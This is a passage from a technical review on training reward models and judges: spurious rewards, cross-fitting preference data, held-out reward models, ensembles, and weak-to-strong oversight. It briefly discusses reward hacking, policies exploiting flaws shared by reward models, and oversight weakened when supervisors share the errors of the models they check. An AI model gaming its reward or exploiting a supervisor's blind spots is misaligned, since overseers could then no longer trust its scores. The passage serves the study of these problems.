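Some biases do seem to have grown. PairRM gained 12 points on average, but its accuracy on RewardBench's Chat Hard category fell from 53% to 43%. He and colleagues attribute such drops to a conflict between the ordinary Chat category, which favors long answers, and Chat Hard, which favors simple ones. If PairRM began with a preference for long answers, it would have labeled many pairs in their favor, and training on those labels would have strengthened the preference. Llama 3 improved in both categories, so the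 drop isn't inevitable.

One way to avoid the feedback loop is to set the labels before training starts. Yue and Vance tried this by sampling 32 answers to each question from the untrained student. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the label. Otherwise, the grader rewarded only "I don't know". Students trained this way scored on average just 0.2 points lower than those trained with the answer key, and refused only about a tenth of the questions about former-state capitals. But on one question set, Qwen scored 3.4 points lower than when trained with the answer key, and its answers with 20 to 25 votes were right only 47% of the time. The answer a model gives most often is a useful label only where the model's confidence is justified, and checking that requires some true labels.

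### Why a gain does not prove the labels were good

It is tempting to judge a labeler by its results: if the trained model improves, the labels must have been informative. Experiments on mathematics show that this inference can fail badly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the model's final answer with the correct one, so no judge is needed. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced that check with increasingly useless ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on the MATH-500 benchmark, improved with all of them:

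| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, mostly gained little from the useless rewards or got worse.

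Shao and colleagues proposed that training was strengthening a habit the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code, and training with the useless rewards raised this share above 90%. The habit improved accuracy, which rose by 15 points when the researchers made the untrained model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python".

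Shao and colleagues used a detail of the training algorithm to explain how random rewards could strengthen a model's existing habits. The algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question, so random rewards should push any answer up as often as down. But the algorithm also limits how much a token's probability can change in one step, typically to 20% of its current value. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the upper limit is 0.6. For a token at 0.85, it would be 1.02, which is higher than any probability can be. The limit therefore restricts increases for uncertain choices but not for near-certain ones, so training favors what the model already tends to do. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain.

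Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, traced the gains to contamination instead. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen reproduced none of the problems in LiveMathBench, which was released after the model. They then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, where correct rewards brought steady improvement and random ones did not. On this account, the random rewards mostly helped the model retrieve answers it had memorized in pretraining.

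Some of the gain may not have come from learning at all. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models scored much better without the chat format used in the tests, so training partly just adapted them to that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also argue that several reported gains, including these, are in doubt because the starting models were measured incorrectly.

The evidence for contamination is strong on MATH-500 but incomplete. Arithmetic exercises are not only newer than competition problems but also different in kind, so random rewards might fail on them for other reasons. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also links the gains to memorized test items, and reports the largest changes on MATH-500 and another benchmark, Minerva Math. Yet when Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each Minerva problem, it completed only 0.4% of them exactly. The model may have memorized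 Minerva's answers but not the wording of its problems, or something other than memory may have raised those scores.

Later studies disagree about the cause. Chen, Li and colleagues (*Exploration vs Exploitation*, 2025) report similar gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model, so they reject contamination as a full explanation. They also calculate that the bias from the algorithm's limit is too small to teach the model anything directly. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that random rewards can help when the prompt leads the starting model to useful behavior, which some of the random updates then reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and training settings.

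If a developer trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a judge's verdicts and its MATH-500 score rises by 24 points, the verdicts may account for only about 3 of those points, because coin tosses would have produced the rest. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including such useless rewards as a control and testing several model families. It also helps to use test questions written after the models' training data. On a 2025 competition that met this condition, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. A control run would still not reveal a loss like that of the former-state capitals, which shows up only when developers break the results down by kind of question.

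## Labeling each example with a model that has not seen it

Cross-fitting gives every example in a dataset a label from a model that did not train on it, without permanently setting any data aside. For preference data, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Split the preference pairs into K parts of about equal size.
2. Train K reward models, leaving a different part out of each one's training data.
3. Label each part with the reward model that did not train on it.

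Suppose K is 5 and the two beach summaries are in part 3. The third reward model trains on parts 1, 2, 4 and 5, then scores both summaries. The difference between the scores gives the pair a soft label. A developer can use that label to correct the recorded verdict, to decide whether to keep the pair, or to train another model. The other four reward models still train on the beach pair.

### Origins in statistics

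David Wolpert used held-out predictions in 1992 for stacking, a way of combining several models. A second-level model takes the first-level models' predictions as input and learns how much weight to give each model. If the first-level models made those predictions on their own training data, one that had memorized every label would look perfect and get nearly all the weight. Stacking therefore uses their predictions on examples they did not train on.

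The term "cross-fitting" became common through double machine learning, a method that Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues published in 2018. Suppose economists want to know how much a job-training program raises wages. They use flexible models to predict wages and enrollment from traits such as age and education. Then they check whether people who enrolled despite a low predicted chance of enrolling also earned more than predicted. If the wage model has memorized everyone's wages, its predictions match the actual wages and leave no differences to study. Cross-fitting avoids this by predicting each person's wage with a model fitted to other people.

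Confident learning, by Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang, is closer to cleaning preference data. It finds likely label errors in a dataset, such as a photo of a dog labeled "cat", by comparing the recorded labels with a model's predictions. The method flags the photo if the model gives "dog" at least as high a probability as it typically gives to photos labeled "dog". An overfitted model would repeat the wrong labels in its training data, so the method uses predictions for each example from a model that was not trained on it.

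### How an accurate teacher can mislead its student

*Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (Dao, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) analyzes how cross-fitting affects distillation. When teacher and student share a training dataset, the student is never trained on the teacher's predictions for new data, so the teacher's accuracy on new data doesn't directly help the student.

Dao and colleagues describe a worst case in which the teacher predicts by averaging the labels of nearby training examples, with weights that grow without limit as the distance shrinks. On a training example, the distance is zero, so the teacher returns the recorded label with full confidence. On new examples, the teacher's error shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows. The student gives the same answer for all examples. Even so, they prove that the student's error never shrinks to zero, however large the dataset.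 With cross-fitting, the student's error does shrink to zero.

The 70–30 example shows how large the error can be. Suppose every pair in a dataset has a short answer that 70% of people would prefer, and one recorded verdict. The teacher gives the short answer a probability of about 70% on a new pair, but 100% or 0% on a training pair, depending on the verdict. Dao and colleagues train the student to match the logarithms of the teacher's probabilities by squared error, and in their experiments on tabular data they raise any probability below 0.001 to 0.001. The logarithm is then 0 for a certain winner and −6.9 for a certain loser. Over all pairs, it averages −2.07 for the short answer and −4.84 for the long one, a difference of 2.76, which corresponds to a 94% chance that the short answer wins. Cross-fitted teachers would have given about 70% on every pair, and the student would have learned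 70%.

This failure depends on the loss function. If the student minimized cross-entropy, the loss that reward models normally use, it would learn the average of the teacher's probabilities, which is still 70%. The memorized labels would be no better or worse than the original human ones, so relabeling the data in-sample would mostly waste effort. The student's estimate would still be distorted if a developer trained it to match a reward model's margins by squared error. Margins of +4 on 70% of the pairs and −4 on the rest average 1.6, which gives the short answer an 83% chance of being preferred instead of 70%.

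Cross-fitting also helps little if the teacher hasn't overfitted. Dao and colleagues prove that ordinary distillation works well when the teacher's probabilities on the training data are accurate and the student is not too complex, so they made the teachers overfit in their experiments. On FICO, a tabular dataset, the teacher was a random forest of 500 decision trees and the students had 1 to 40 trees. Cross-fitting with ten parts raised the students' AUC (the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one) by up to 4 percentage points. In the paper's introduction, though, they credit the same gain to cross-fitting combined with another technique, loss correction.

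The researchers trained small neural networks to learn from larger "teacher" networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, without the random flipping and cropping that normally limit overfitting. Their methods improved accuracy by up to 1.5%, and cross-fitting helped most with the deepest teachers. The effect was clearest in the test loss, as we'd expect if memorization mainly makes the teacher overconfident.

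Loss correction deals with the opposite problem, a teacher that has learned too little. It adds a term to the student's loss based on the difference between the recorded label and the teacher's prediction. When Dao and colleagues limited the depth of the teacher's trees on another dataset, some corrected students did better than their teachers. But if the teacher has memorized the label, the difference is zero and the term vanishes. Loss correction therefore works best when the teacher's predictions are for examples it was not trained on.

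### Dividing a preference dataset

With 100,000 preference pairs and K = 5, each reward model trains on 80,000 pairs and labels the other 20,000. To measure memorization, Verhoeven and colleagues used a procedure much like repeating a five-part split five times. The average probability from the five models that had not trained on a pair is in effect a cross-fitted label. But they used these probabilities only for analysis, not to train another model.

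All pairs from one prompt should go into the same part, because splitting pairs at random can reveal held-out verdicts. If a labeler ranked nine summaries of the beach post, the ranking yields 36 pairs. When one of them is held out at random, each of its two summaries still appears in five or six training pairs on average. A reward model could then learn that the third-ranked summary beat the fourth and that the fourth beat the sixth, which together imply the held-out verdict that the third beat the sixth. All turns of a conversation should also go into the same part, since the later prompts contain the earlier ones.

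Verhoeven and colleagues also kept all of a user's pairs together. Whether a developer should do the same depends on what the label is meant to predict. If it should reflect what people in general prefer, there is reason to keep the pairs together, because a reward model that has learned the user's taste from their other verdicts will partly reproduce that taste in its label. If the system is meant to adapt to individual users, those other verdicts are legitimate evidence, and the pairs can be split.

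Separating users and prompts at once takes a lot of compute when several users have judged the same prompts, as in the COMMUNITY dataset. A developer could divide the users and the prompts into five groups each, which makes 25 blocks of pairs. The reward model for each block can't train on data from that block's users or prompts, so it trains on 16 of the 25 blocks, or 64% of the data if the blocks are equal in size. Labeling the whole dataset this way takes 25 reward models.

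Near duplicates need the same care as exact ones. Public preference datasets overlap, so a prompt in part 3 may have a slightly reworded copy in part 1, with its own verdict. The developer should group similar prompts before splitting and assign each group to one part. As in searches for benchmark contamination, the matching can be too strict and miss reworded copies, or too loose and merge unrelated prompts. Merging unrelated prompts is the safer mistake here because it only makes the parts less even, unless it links so many prompts that much of the dataset ends up in one group.

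Tuning can also leak information about the held-out part to the model. If the developer decides when to stop training the third reward model by checking its accuracy on part 3, the recorded verdicts in part 3 influence the labels the model will produce. The developer can avoid this by checking accuracy on a small validation set from the other four parts.

### Comparing and routing scores

Scores from different reward models are not on a common scale. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score does not change the loss. One reward model might score the two beach summaries 2.0 and 1.2, and another might score them 7.0 and 6.2. Both give the first summary a 69% chance of winning. But if the first model scored the first summary and the second model scored the second, the first summary would appear to lose by 4.2. The same reward model must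 therefore score both answers in a pair, or all the answers when a developer picks the best of several.

Margins are easier to compare across models, but they can still differ in scale, since a reward model that trains longer usually produces wider margins. A confidence filter with one cutoff would then keep more pairs from some parts of the data than from others. The developer can correct for this by rescaling each model's margins using a shared set of pairs that none of the models trained on.

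Cross-fitting can also extend to online reinforcement learning that reuses prompts from the preference data. The training program looks up which part of the data a prompt came from and sends the policy's answer to the reward model that did not train on that part. For prompts from elsewhere, any of the reward models can score the answer, or the program can average the scores from all of them.

Routing works most easily with algorithms that compare each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same prompt, because any constant added to a model's scores cancels out. Other algorithms need the scores put on a common scale first. Keeping five reward models loaded takes less memory with LoRA, since all five can share one frozen base model. In Verhoeven and colleagues' setup, the five sets of added weights would total roughly a tenth of the base model's size.

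A possible side benefit is that the policy has to score well with five reward models instead of one. An odd phrase that only one model overrates would earn extra reward on only about a fifth of the prompts. Exploiting a flaw that all five share, such as a preference for long answers, would still earn extra reward on every prompt.

Routing each example to a model that has not seen it may not be worth the trouble, because exposure to the prompt alone may do little harm. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used 137,000 prompts from their preference data and 369,000 generated by a language model. Reinforcement learning was about equally efficient on both kinds. This is weak evidence that familiar prompts cause no serious problems, since efficiency doesn't measure whether people would have agreed with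 the rewards.

A simpler remedy is to use prompts the labeler has not seen. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes a pool of 1.25 million prompts for reinforcement learning that does not overlap with the prompts for supervised fine-tuning. A developer with that many prompts could also exclude any that appear in the reward model's preference data.

### What splitting costs

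Each cross-fitted reward model trains on less data. Stiennon and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the training data raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. If that holds at every size, the loss from leaving out one part is:

accuracy lost = 1.1 × log₂(K / (K − 1)) points

Bai and colleagues also found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, which supports the form of this estimate, though not the exact figure. The table gives the amount of training as a multiple of one run on the full dataset.

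| K | Data used by each reward model | Accuracy lost | Total training cost | Training data shared by any two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1.1 points | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 0.35 points | 4 | 75% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.17 points | 9 | 89% |
| 20 | 95% | 0.08 points | 19 | 95% |

Five parts seem a reasonable choice, since using ten would recover about 0.2 points but require more than twice as much training. The 25-block design would lose about 0.7 points and require as much training as 16 full runs. These estimates assume that a held-out part resembles the rest of the data. The loss will be larger on pairs where the user's taste or the prompt's subject appears only in the held-out part.

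A standard five-part split also gives each pair only one held-out prediction, which makes the labels noisier than an average of several would be.

The larger drawback may be that a held-out label doesn't use the recorded verdict, which is often the best evidence about that pair. Suppose a reward model can't distinguish two equally common kinds of pairs, one where 80% of people prefer A and one where 80% prefer B. It gives every pair a held-out label of 50%. If a person has chosen A, the pair is probably of the first kind, and the chance that another person would also choose A is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%.

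| Label for a pair where one person chose A | Probability that A wins | Expected loss on another person's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out | 50% | 0.69 |
| Ideal | 68% | 0.63 |
| Memorized | 98% | 1.27 |

The held-out label is much better calibrated than the memorized one, but it doesn't indicate which answer is better, while the memorized label picks the more popular answer 80% of the time. A developer who needs only a winner would do better to keep the recorded verdict here. For soft labels, a weighted average of the held-out label and the verdict is better than either alone, and the best weight for the verdict in this example is 36%. On real data, the developer could choose the weight that best predicts a second person's verdicts on a sample of pairs. Iterative data smoothing also mixes predictions with recorded labels, but its predictions come from a model trained on those labels.

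Holding out data can be a mistake when the labels are reliable. Singh and colleagues trained a math judge from Mistral-24B, and holding out the problems would have lowered its accuracy by about 9 points. Cross-fitting is more useful when the training verdicts are noisy or contested, because memorizing them does more harm.

### Checking a policy with a held-out reward model

Researchers have more often used held-out reward models to check a policy than to produce its training labels. In the 2022 Anthropic experiment mentioned earlier, Bai and colleagues trained two preference models on separate halves of the data. They trained the policy on rewards from the "train" model and used the "test" model only to score it. The two models' scores eventually diverged.

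The full experiment covered seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one series, a 52-billion-parameter preference model supplied the reward for every policy. In another, each policy trained against a preference model of its own size. Larger preference models were more robust, and policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter test model. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the training and test preference models may fail in the same ways. They consider it more rigorous to have people compare snapshots of the policy, though this is slower and more expensive.

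In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) repeated the idea without reinforcement learning. They trained two preference models on separate sets of 10,000 pairs and had a language model write up to 256 answers to each of 100 prompts. For each prompt, they picked the answer that the first preference model scored highest. The gap between the two models' scores for that answer grew with the number of answers they chose from.

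Neither model had trained on those 100 prompts, so the gap can't come from memorized verdicts about them. Selecting the highest-scoring answer is enough to produce a gap. Suppose the two models' scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.8. The answer that the first model scores highest out of 16 will be about 1.8 standard deviations above average on its own scale and 1.4 on the second model's. With 256 answers, it will be about 2.8 and 2.3. The answer scores highest partly because it is good and partly because errors in the first model's scoring raised its score, and the second model doesn't share all of those errors. Some of the gap in Anthropic's experiment presumably came from selection too, so its size doesn't measure exposure.

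Go and colleagues proposed a preference model with a much smaller gap. A language model, either GPT-3.5 or Flan-T5, rates each answer on 13 features, such as readability and factual accuracy, and a logistic regression combines the ratings. The regression has only 14 coefficients in this experiment, so it can hardly memorize 10,000 verdicts. However, both versions of the preference model use ratings from the same language model. If the language model overrates an answer, both scores rise and the gap stays small.

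Two further tests address this concern. In one, a separate "gold" preference model supplied the labels and the true scores, and the compositional models diverged from it less than standard ones did. In the other, Claude compared the answer a preference model ranked highest out of 16 with a random answer from the same 16. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the top-ranked answer won 74% of the time when the compositional model built on Flan-T5 chose it, and 59% when a standard model built on Flan-T5 did. These results suggest that limiting what a labeler can learn may protect against overfitting at least as well as splitting the data.

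The reward models from a five-part split would provide a less independent check than two models trained on separate halves. Any two of the five share three quarters of their training data, so they will also share many memorized verdicts. For the strictest check, the test model should be trained on separate data, even if that makes it less accurate.

Some studies use "held-out" to mean a judge that was not used in training, rather than data that was not used in training. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) trains language models to predict the score a judge will give their answers, and reports that the improvements persist when other judges do the scoring. This shows that the models did not merely learn one judge's preferences, but the other judges may still have seen the questions or answers before.

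### Ensembles trained on all the data

A common alternative is to train several reward models on the full dataset, with different random seeds, and average their scores. Averaging cancels some of the random error, but if every model has memorized the same wrong verdict, the average will be wrong too. On a 70–30 pair where the recorded winner is the more popular answer, five models that have memorized the verdict might each give a margin of 4, so their average would also be 4.

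The same problem can arise with cross-fitted models if a developer averages all five to label the original data, because four of them have trained on any given pair. If those four give a margin of 4 and the fifth gives the ideal 0.85, the average is about 3.4. The developer should label each original pair using only the reward model that did not train on it. None of the five has trained on new prompts, so averaging them makes sense there.

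Disagreement within an ensemble can also reveal answers unlike the training data. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) detects them using the standard deviation of scores from reward models trained on different data splits or with different seeds. The models score such answers differently because the training data doesn't determine what the score should be. But they all agree on a memorized pair, even when its label is wrong, because the answer is set by the data.

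Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that averaging an ensemble of reward models reduced reward hacking, and that it worked better when the models came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Neither kind of ensemble eliminated the problem, because all the models shared some errors. Splitting the preference data can't provide the variety that comes from different pretraining runs.

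*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) takes this further by using a panel of different language models. It rewarded a policy when its answer to a math problem matched the panel's consensus. The policy gained 4.5 points on MATH-500 this way, compared with 1.5 points when rewarded for matching its own most common answer and 5.5 points when rewarded for matching the correct answer. In another run, the policy gained 8.5 points with the panel and 10.5 with the correct answers.

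The experiments with random rewards showed that a gain on MATH-500 doesn't prove a reward was informative. The panel's advantage over the policy's own majority vote is better evidence, because both rewards trained the same policy on the same problems. This advantage fits the paper's explanation that other models don't share all of the policy's systematic errors. However, the models may still share errors from pretraining, and open-ended answers rarely match closely enough for a simple vote.

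### Exposure that no split removes

Splitting the preference data does not remove exposure from pretraining, since all K models usually share a pretrained base. Developers cannot use cross-fitting for a judge that they only prompt, because they do no training on the labeled data that could be split.

Splitting a dataset by user also doesn't remove patterns that run through all of it, such as the reward models' preference for certain chatbots in PRISM, because each part probably contains answers from all 21 chatbots. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that benchmarks hold out whole chatbots or groups of users instead. If all pairings of the 21 chatbots were equally common, removing one chatbot would leave about 90% of the comparisons between different chatbots, so holding one out is practical for a test. Labeling a whole dataset this way is harder, because most pairs involve two different chatbots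 and the labeler would have to be trained without answers from either.

Held-out labels also don't remove length bias, and they may strengthen it. Splitting the data by length would not help, because a model trained only on pairs of short answers would be unreliable on long ones.

### The missing test

No published study appears to have compared cross-fitted labels with in-sample ones in RLHF or RLAIF. The results from Dao and colleagues concern random forests and image classifiers. Verhoeven and colleagues compared predictions on seen and unseen preference pairs, but only for human labels, and they left reward models trained on AI feedback to future work.

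Some recent methods have an obvious place for cross-fitting. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, adapt a family of statistical estimators that includes double machine learning. They estimate how often a policy's answers would beat those of a reference policy, the model that wrote the answers in the dataset. In simplified form:

estimated win rate = win rate predicted by a preference model + average of [weight × (recorded verdict − predicted verdict)]

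The weights reflect how much more or less likely the new policy is than the reference policy to write each recorded answer. The second term corrects the preference model's mistakes. Statisticians call such methods doubly robust because the estimate approaches the true value as the data grows if either the preference model or the reference policy is right.

Xu and colleagues allow developers to estimate the preference model from the same dataset that the correction uses. If the model memorizes the recorded choices, the correction could stop working. For example, take a pair where the labeler had a 70% chance of choosing A and did choose it. A model that had not seen the pair might predict 70%, which differs from the recorded choice by 0.30, while a model that had memorized it might predict 98%, leaving a difference of only 0.02 for the correction to learn from. The preference model could then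 be badly wrong about the new policy's answers with almost no sign of the error in the recorded pairs.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou et al., 2025) uses a related correction when training a reward model or a policy. The method first trains an auxiliary preference model. The main model's loss is its usual loss on the recorded verdicts, minus its loss on the auxiliary model's predictions for the same pairs, plus its loss on the auxiliary model's predictions for newly written pairs. If the auxiliary model has memorized the recorded verdicts, the first two terms cancel. The main model learns only from the auxiliary model's predictions for the new pairs, and the human verdicts no longer correct those predictions.

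The main text of the paper does not mention cross-fitting, but the method still worked well. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT judged the method's answers better than those of standard DPO about 80% of the time. Perhaps the auxiliary model had not memorized much, or its labels for new answers were useful enough even if it had. Running the same method with a cross-fitted auxiliary model would help distinguish these explanations and would require no new human labels.

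## Oversight of models stronger than the labeler

A developer who doubts a labeler's verdicts can usually ask people to check a sample. This doesn't work when the task is too hard for people to check, such as a very large program or a proof that few mathematicians could follow. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a model on tasks where the supervisor can't reliably tell whether an answer is right.

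Training a labeler on the data it grades is a bigger worry when the model it oversees is stronger than the labeler, because the problem is harder to detect. Developers normally discover that a reward model has memorized its training pairs by testing it on trusted labels from another source. Without such labels, they tend to rely on agreement between models, but the models may agree only because they learned the same mistake.

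### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

In the standard experiment, researchers use tasks that people can check but treat them as if people couldn't. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small language model on correct labels to make a weak supervisor. The supervisor then labeled more examples, and a much larger model, the student, trained on those labels. All the models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The tasks were 22 language datasets, chess puzzles and the human comparisons behind ChatGPT's reward models.

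The weak supervisor in this experiment labeled only data it hadn't trained on. For each language dataset, the researchers trained it on one half and had it label the other. They kept related items in the same half. This mattered because they had turned each multiple-choice question into one item per candidate answer, and a supervisor that had learned the right answer in its own half could have rejected the wrong ones in the other half without knowing anything about the subject. For chess, the supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and labeled another 50,000. The researchers also split the reward-modeling data in half, but they don't mention keeping comparisons from the same conversation together.

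Their measure of success is the share of the gap between the two models that the student closes:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

All three terms are accuracies on test questions. The ceiling is the large model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 70%, the student scores 78% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 40% of the gap.

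Students nearly always beat their supervisors. The largest students often recovered more than half of the gap on the language tasks, but usually about 10% on reward modeling. An extra loss term that rewarded the student for sticking to its own confident predictions helped a lot on the language tasks, raising the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and the largest student. As with self-training, though, the term will also reinforce the student's confident mistakes.

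The measure also leaves out how good the large model was before it saw any weak labels. The model's pretraining data included chess games, and some students of very weak supervisors did worse on chess puzzles than the same model with no puzzle training. A student like that can still beat its supervisor, and so score above zero, even though the labels made it worse.

### If the supervisor had labeled its own training data

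Suppose the researchers had skipped the split and let the supervisor label the examples it had trained on. This would not make the supervisor more accurate on new questions, but its labels would make it look much more accurate than it is. The figures below are invented to show the effect.

| Labels the student trains on | Accuracy of the labels | Supervisor on new questions | Student on new questions | Gap recovered |
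|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out | 70% | 70% | 78% | 40% |
| In-sample, partly memorized | 95% | 70% | 88% | 90% |
| In-sample, fully memorized | 100% | 70% | 90% | 100% |

In the last row, the supervisor only repeats the correct labels it memorized, so the student is the same as the ceiling model. The experiment would show perfect success however weak the supervisor was. Nobody could repeat that success on a task that people can't check, because the supervisor would have no correct labels to memorize.

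The risk would have been greatest in chess, where the supervisors trained on their puzzles for five epochs. In reward modeling, they trained for only one, but the "correct" labels were human verdicts, and most people would presumably disagree with some of them. A supervisor that had memorized those verdicts would make scattered mistakes instead of its own systematic ones. Students are less likely to learn scattered mistakes, so this too would have made the results look better.

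Even with held-out labels, Burns and colleagues relied on correct answers in ways that a real supervisor couldn't. They found that when the student was much larger than the supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. The student had not seen any example twice, so it was learning the supervisor's habits, not memorizing individual labels through repetition. On the language tasks, using correct labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training recovered about 10 percentage points more of the gap. The researchers call this cheating because it needs labels that the experiment assumes nobody has. They also checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, but kept the largest model and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

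### Why equally accurate labels can produce different students

Weak labels that are equally accurate can produce students of very different accuracy. In an appendix, the researchers tested this on SciQ, a dataset of school science questions, using simple classifiers that read a language model's internal features. The supervisor could use only some of the features, while the student could use all of them and so could copy the supervisor exactly. The student mostly did so, and ended up hardly more accurate than the supervisor. The researchers then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones, flipping enough of them at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels.

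Random errors largely cancel out. But if the errors all fall on the longest questions, a rule that reproduces them fits the labels better than the correct rule does. In another test, with full fine-tuning, students picked up the length error quickly.

In the most extreme version, every question included an added sentence that gave the supervisor's opinion and asked what the student thought, so the student needed only to repeat that opinion. The average share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the extra confidence term.

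Yue and Vance's reward experiments showed the same contrast between isolated errors and errors that follow a pattern. Two supervisors with the same measured accuracy could therefore differ greatly in how well they train a model, depending on which kind of exposure caused their errors.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, turn this into a theory of how to choose among several supervisors. They measure error as the average squared difference from the truth, and they assume a linear student, such as a new final layer on top of a frozen model. In the simplest case:

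student's error = error after training on correct labels + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Those figures would arise if one kind of supervisor mistake added 4 to the error and another added 1, and a student trained on correct labels had an error of 2. A student that could represent only the smaller mistake would have an error of 2 + 1 = 3, while one that could represent only the larger mistake would have an error of 2 + 4 = 6, which is higher than its supervisor's.

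More unlabeled data doesn't solve the problem. Li and Cai construct two possible worlds in which the questions, the supervisors' labels and the resulting students are all identical, and only the truth differs. In one world, training on the first supervisor's labels lowers the error from 11.25 to 8.25. In the other, it raises the error from 3.25 to 4.25. The developer couldn't tell which world is real by comparing the supervisors with one another, because their disagreements don't reveal the error they share.

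Some correct labels are therefore necessary, but perhaps not many. With five supervisors to choose from, at most four unknown quantities determine the best mixture, however large the student is. The number of labels needed to estimate them still depends on how noisy the labels are and how close the options are. The theory explains why accuracy can mislead, but it doesn't provide a procedure to follow, because it doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model.

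### Letting the strong model correct the labels

Another approach is label refinement, in which a developer shows the strong model some weakly labeled examples and has it write new labels for its own training. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) argues that refinement is inherently limited. In the paper's simplified account, a pretrained model has several ways of answering, and aligning it changes only how often it uses each.

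Suppose the developer wants the model to always answer in way A. After reading the weakly labeled examples, the model still answers in way B 10% of the time, because the examples don't make clear which way the developer wants. Then 10% of the refined labels follow B, and refining more prompts in the same way doesn't reduce that share. Training directly on the weak labels also leaves a lasting error, since those labels are biased too. Somerstep and colleagues describe an idealized procedure that avoids both errors, but they concede that it may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. Other theorists have made different assumptions and concluded that direct training on weak labels can work, so the argument shows only that refinement can fail in this way.

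Refinement is also a form of self-training, so a mistake the strong model picked up in pretraining can return as a training label.

### Errors that the supervisor and student share

Cross-fitting can't remove an error that comes from pretraining. If the supervisor and the student both learned from the same web pages that a false claim is true, the supervisor labels the claim as true, the student already agrees, and nothing in the training data corrects the error.

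To study shared errors, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models with these accuracies would pick the same answer if their mistakes were unrelated. Take two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would pick the same wrong option on about 1%, for an expected agreement of 65%. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is 0.42. (The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to each option instead of only their top choices.)

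The researchers repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students had 7 to 9 billion. Students improved less when they started out more similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this came from differences in accuracy. Controlling for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student weakened the correlation to −0.35, which is still statistically significant.

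Goel and colleagues also looked at test questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. Students trained on the weak labels answered 42.2% of these correctly, which the researchers attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some of these correct answers are probably due to chance. Two large models trained on different labels will disagree on borderline questions regardless of what the supervisor knew, and selecting questions that the ceiling model got wrong gives the student an advantage. Testing a second ceiling model, trained on correct labels with a different random seed, on the same questions would show how large this advantage is.

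When AI judges graded answers without a reference answer, they favored models whose mistakes resembled their own. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model was 10 percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

Researchers compared models of similar accuracy from different developers, using 130 models on a public leaderboard, and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, a stronger supervisor will catch more errors overall but may be less independent of the model it supervises.

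The cause of this trend is unclear. Shared pretraining data is an obvious possible cause, but Goel and colleagues did not vary the data. Wrong answer keys could also contribute. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer are counted as sharing a mistake, and more capable models would do this more often. Goel and colleagues checked whether harder questions explained the trend and found only a slight effect.

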